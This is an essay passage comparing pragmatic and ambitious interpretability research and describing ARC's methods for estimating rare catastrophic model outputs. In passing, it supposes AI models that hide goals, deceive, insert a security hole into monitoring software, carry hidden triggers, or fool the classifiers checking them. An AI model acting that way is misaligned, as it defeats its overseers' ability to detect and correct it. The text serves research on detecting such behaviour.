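### The case for partial understanding

Nanda's team gave several other reasons for changing direction. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a lower error let anyone do. The team felt it learned much more once it tried the autoencoders on practical tasks, such as building probes.

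The team also saw obstacles that more effort might not remove:

- The reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders shows no sign of going away.
- Models often compensate when researchers disable a part, so interventions don't give clean information about what the part does.
- Models increasingly work through long conversations and use other software, which makes the algorithm to be explained much more complicated.
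- Networks designed to be interpretable remain too expensive to compete with the most capable models.

The team thinks very powerful AI could arrive within two to five years, and it particularly values work that would be useful by then. It therefore recommends choosing a task with a measurable result, trying the simplest method first and adding complexity only if that fails. The task can be a test of understanding, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, or finding the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving someone.

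Nanda gives an example of how partial understanding could help. Suppose a company catches its model putting a security hole into important monitoring software. The model may have done it deliberately, or it may have been confused. The company needs a rigorous account of this one event before it can respond properly, and researchers can work on that without explaining the rest of the model. Nanda describes the older hope of reverse-engineering a model "so we can say for sure there's no deception there" as too narrow an idea of what the field is for.

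The practical tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception. The team itself gives this example and advises researchers to keep checking whether success on the task still reflects the real goal. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the stronger objection that comparing interpretability with methods that ignore a model's internals selects for work that wins the comparison, whether or not it produces understanding. This risk is real, but smaller for tasks like finding a hidden goal.

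### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program by adding commands that print a few values as it runs. Each run gives only a little information, and the picture it gives may be wrong. A proper debugger, which shows the program's internal state, can reveal several mistaken assumptions at once. Gao expects interpretability to bring the same benefit when behaviour alone can't separate two hypotheses about a model, such as that it is honest and that it is scheming against its developers.

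Gao's other main reason is that future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones. People sometimes repair software by switching settings on and off until it works, and have no idea when it will break again. Researchers who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know which changes would make it fail. In effect, Gao wants abstractions whose limits are as visible as those of the gear model.

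Gao also disputes the claim that ambitious work lacks good measures of progress. Researchers can replace activations with values predicted from a written explanation and check whether the model performs as well as before. But he admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones. This leaves plenty of room for measurable progress but also shows how far the field is from full understanding.

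Gao cites smaller circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a model completes sentences with two names, like the one about Juana and Kristi. Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in all, and left out the blocks of neurons. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. A person can often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

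The comparison makes the newer circuits look better than they should, because Gao's team trained new models with sparse connections instead of explaining an existing one. Neurons chosen at random from these models are also much harder to interpret than the ones in the published circuits. Gao mentions both limits, and thinks researchers could extend the method to existing models. His next goal is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. He concedes that people may never fully understand neural networks, but thinks the possible benefit justifies the attempt.

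#### What one answer depends on

A commenter under Gao's post asked what full understanding would mean and considered three possibilities.

1. A person could answer any question about the model at once. The commenter thinks this is unattainable because, as Lillicrap and Kording also argued, models contain too much detail.
2. A person could answer any particular question, given enough time. But to be certain of even one answer, the person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes it wrong, which again requires all the detail.
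3. A person could give answers that are not certain but are much more reliable than those from simpler methods. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this, but models that compensate for damage, and attention heads that work against the model's own answer, make it hard in practice. The commenter also doubts that such a modest aim still deserves to be called ambitious.

The argument about the second possibility is the most important because it shows that being certain of even a single answer means claiming that nothing the abstraction leaves out would change it. Answers on demand can still be useful without that certainty. Programmers rely on the memory abstraction although Rowhammer is possible, and a mechanic can diagnose a slipping gear without examining every atom. But their confidence comes partly from long experience with similar machines, and people have much less experience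 with each new kind of model.

Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether people might explain a model's behaviour separately on many small sets of inputs without ever finding an explanation that holds for all of them. Similarly, each page of an atlas is accurate, but no single flat page can show the whole globe without distortion. A collection of such explanations could answer most particular questions, but it could support a claim that something is absent only if it covered every input that might matter and researchers knew that none was missing.

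The two sides disagree more about where to put effort than about methods. Nanda's team calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't want everyone to stop pursuing it. The critical commenter likes most of the ambitious projects and thinks many are more likely to apply to future systems. The Sonnet 4.5 case is good evidence that partial understanding can be enough to show that something is present in a model. Neither side yet has a working method for supporting broad claims that something is absent from a large model.

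### Estimates without proof or samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to estimate the probability that a model will do something catastrophic, which may be possible even if nobody can prove that it never will. The usual method is to run the model on many random inputs and count how often it happens, but this fails for very rare events. If something happens once in a billion inputs, a million trials will almost certainly miss it.

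A heuristic argument estimates a network's behaviour from its structure, without proof. It treats quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason to connect them, whereas a compact proof assumes the worst case for everything it leaves unexplained.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each has a probability of one in a million, and the model's structure suggests that they are independent. The estimate is then

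10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding this by counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

The estimate assumes that nothing important connects the three conditions, and it could be badly wrong if they are connected. Suppose one rare phrase, which occurs once in ten million inputs, makes all three conditions true. Each condition can still have a probability of one in a million, so measuring each one separately would give the same results as before. But the true probability of a catastrophe is at least 10⁻⁷, which is 100 billion times the estimate.

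ARC therefore wants to give the estimating program an explanation of the network that includes such connections. The explanation could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since only a program has to use it. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets a program estimate average outputs at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

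ARC requires the explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that it doesn't simply contain the answer. The explanation must also be possible to find, and ARC hopes that a program could build it while the network trains, using no more compute than the training does.

#### Results for untrained networks

In 2025, ARC reported methods that compete with sampling on several random mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random list of logical conditions can be satisfied by chance. It also made progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, but had not solved that case.

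In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, published a method for multi-layer perceptrons with random weights. It estimates a network's average output without running the network on any input. For example, suppose two inputs vary independently around zero, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a neuron gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of

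√(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.

If the neuron replaces negative sums with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. This calculation uses no samples.

After that step, the values no longer follow a bell curve, and neurons that share inputs are no longer independent. The method therefore tracks quantities called cumulants, which include averages, variances, correlations between pairs of neurons, and relationships among three or more neurons. It updates them layer by layer and ignores the most complicated ones. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

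Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small error, the method takes less time than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers neurons that apply a polynomial, but the experiments used ordinary neurons, which replace negative sums with zero. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions of the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases, they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

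The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method could sometimes estimate probabilities a hundred times smaller than sampling could detect with the same computation, with an error of less than 30 per cent. For example, with the computation needed for a million samples, it might estimate the probability of an event that happens once in 100 million inputs. A million samples would usually include no such event, so sampling would give an estimate of zero.

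The researchers also used the estimates to train one network to imitate another. This worked no better than ordinary training, but ARC hopes similar training could one day make a model avoid a dangerous event that never occurred in its training examples.

So far, the method depends on the weights being random. In a random network, the complicated relationships among neurons are mostly small enough to ignore, but training can make a few of them very important, and the program would need information about which ones. A hidden trigger for bad behaviour would be this kind of relationship. ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. It expects the next step, tracking what each round of training changes, to be much harder. The method also gets less accurate as networks get deeper, and its programs often take longer than sampling on real hardware, even though they do less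 arithmetic. ARC published a trained network with only 432 parameters as a challenge, and in January 2026 a method that matched sampling on it would still have counted as a major breakthrough.

Even a method that worked on large trained models would leave two gaps. First, someone has to specify which outputs count as catastrophic, and ARC expects that a model smarter than the program classifying its outputs could find ways to fool that program. Second, the estimated probability of a catastrophic output applies only to a particular distribution of inputs. A probability of one in a trillion is reassuring if inputs arrive at random, but much less so if an attacker can search for an input that causes a failure, as attackers did with Rowhammer.
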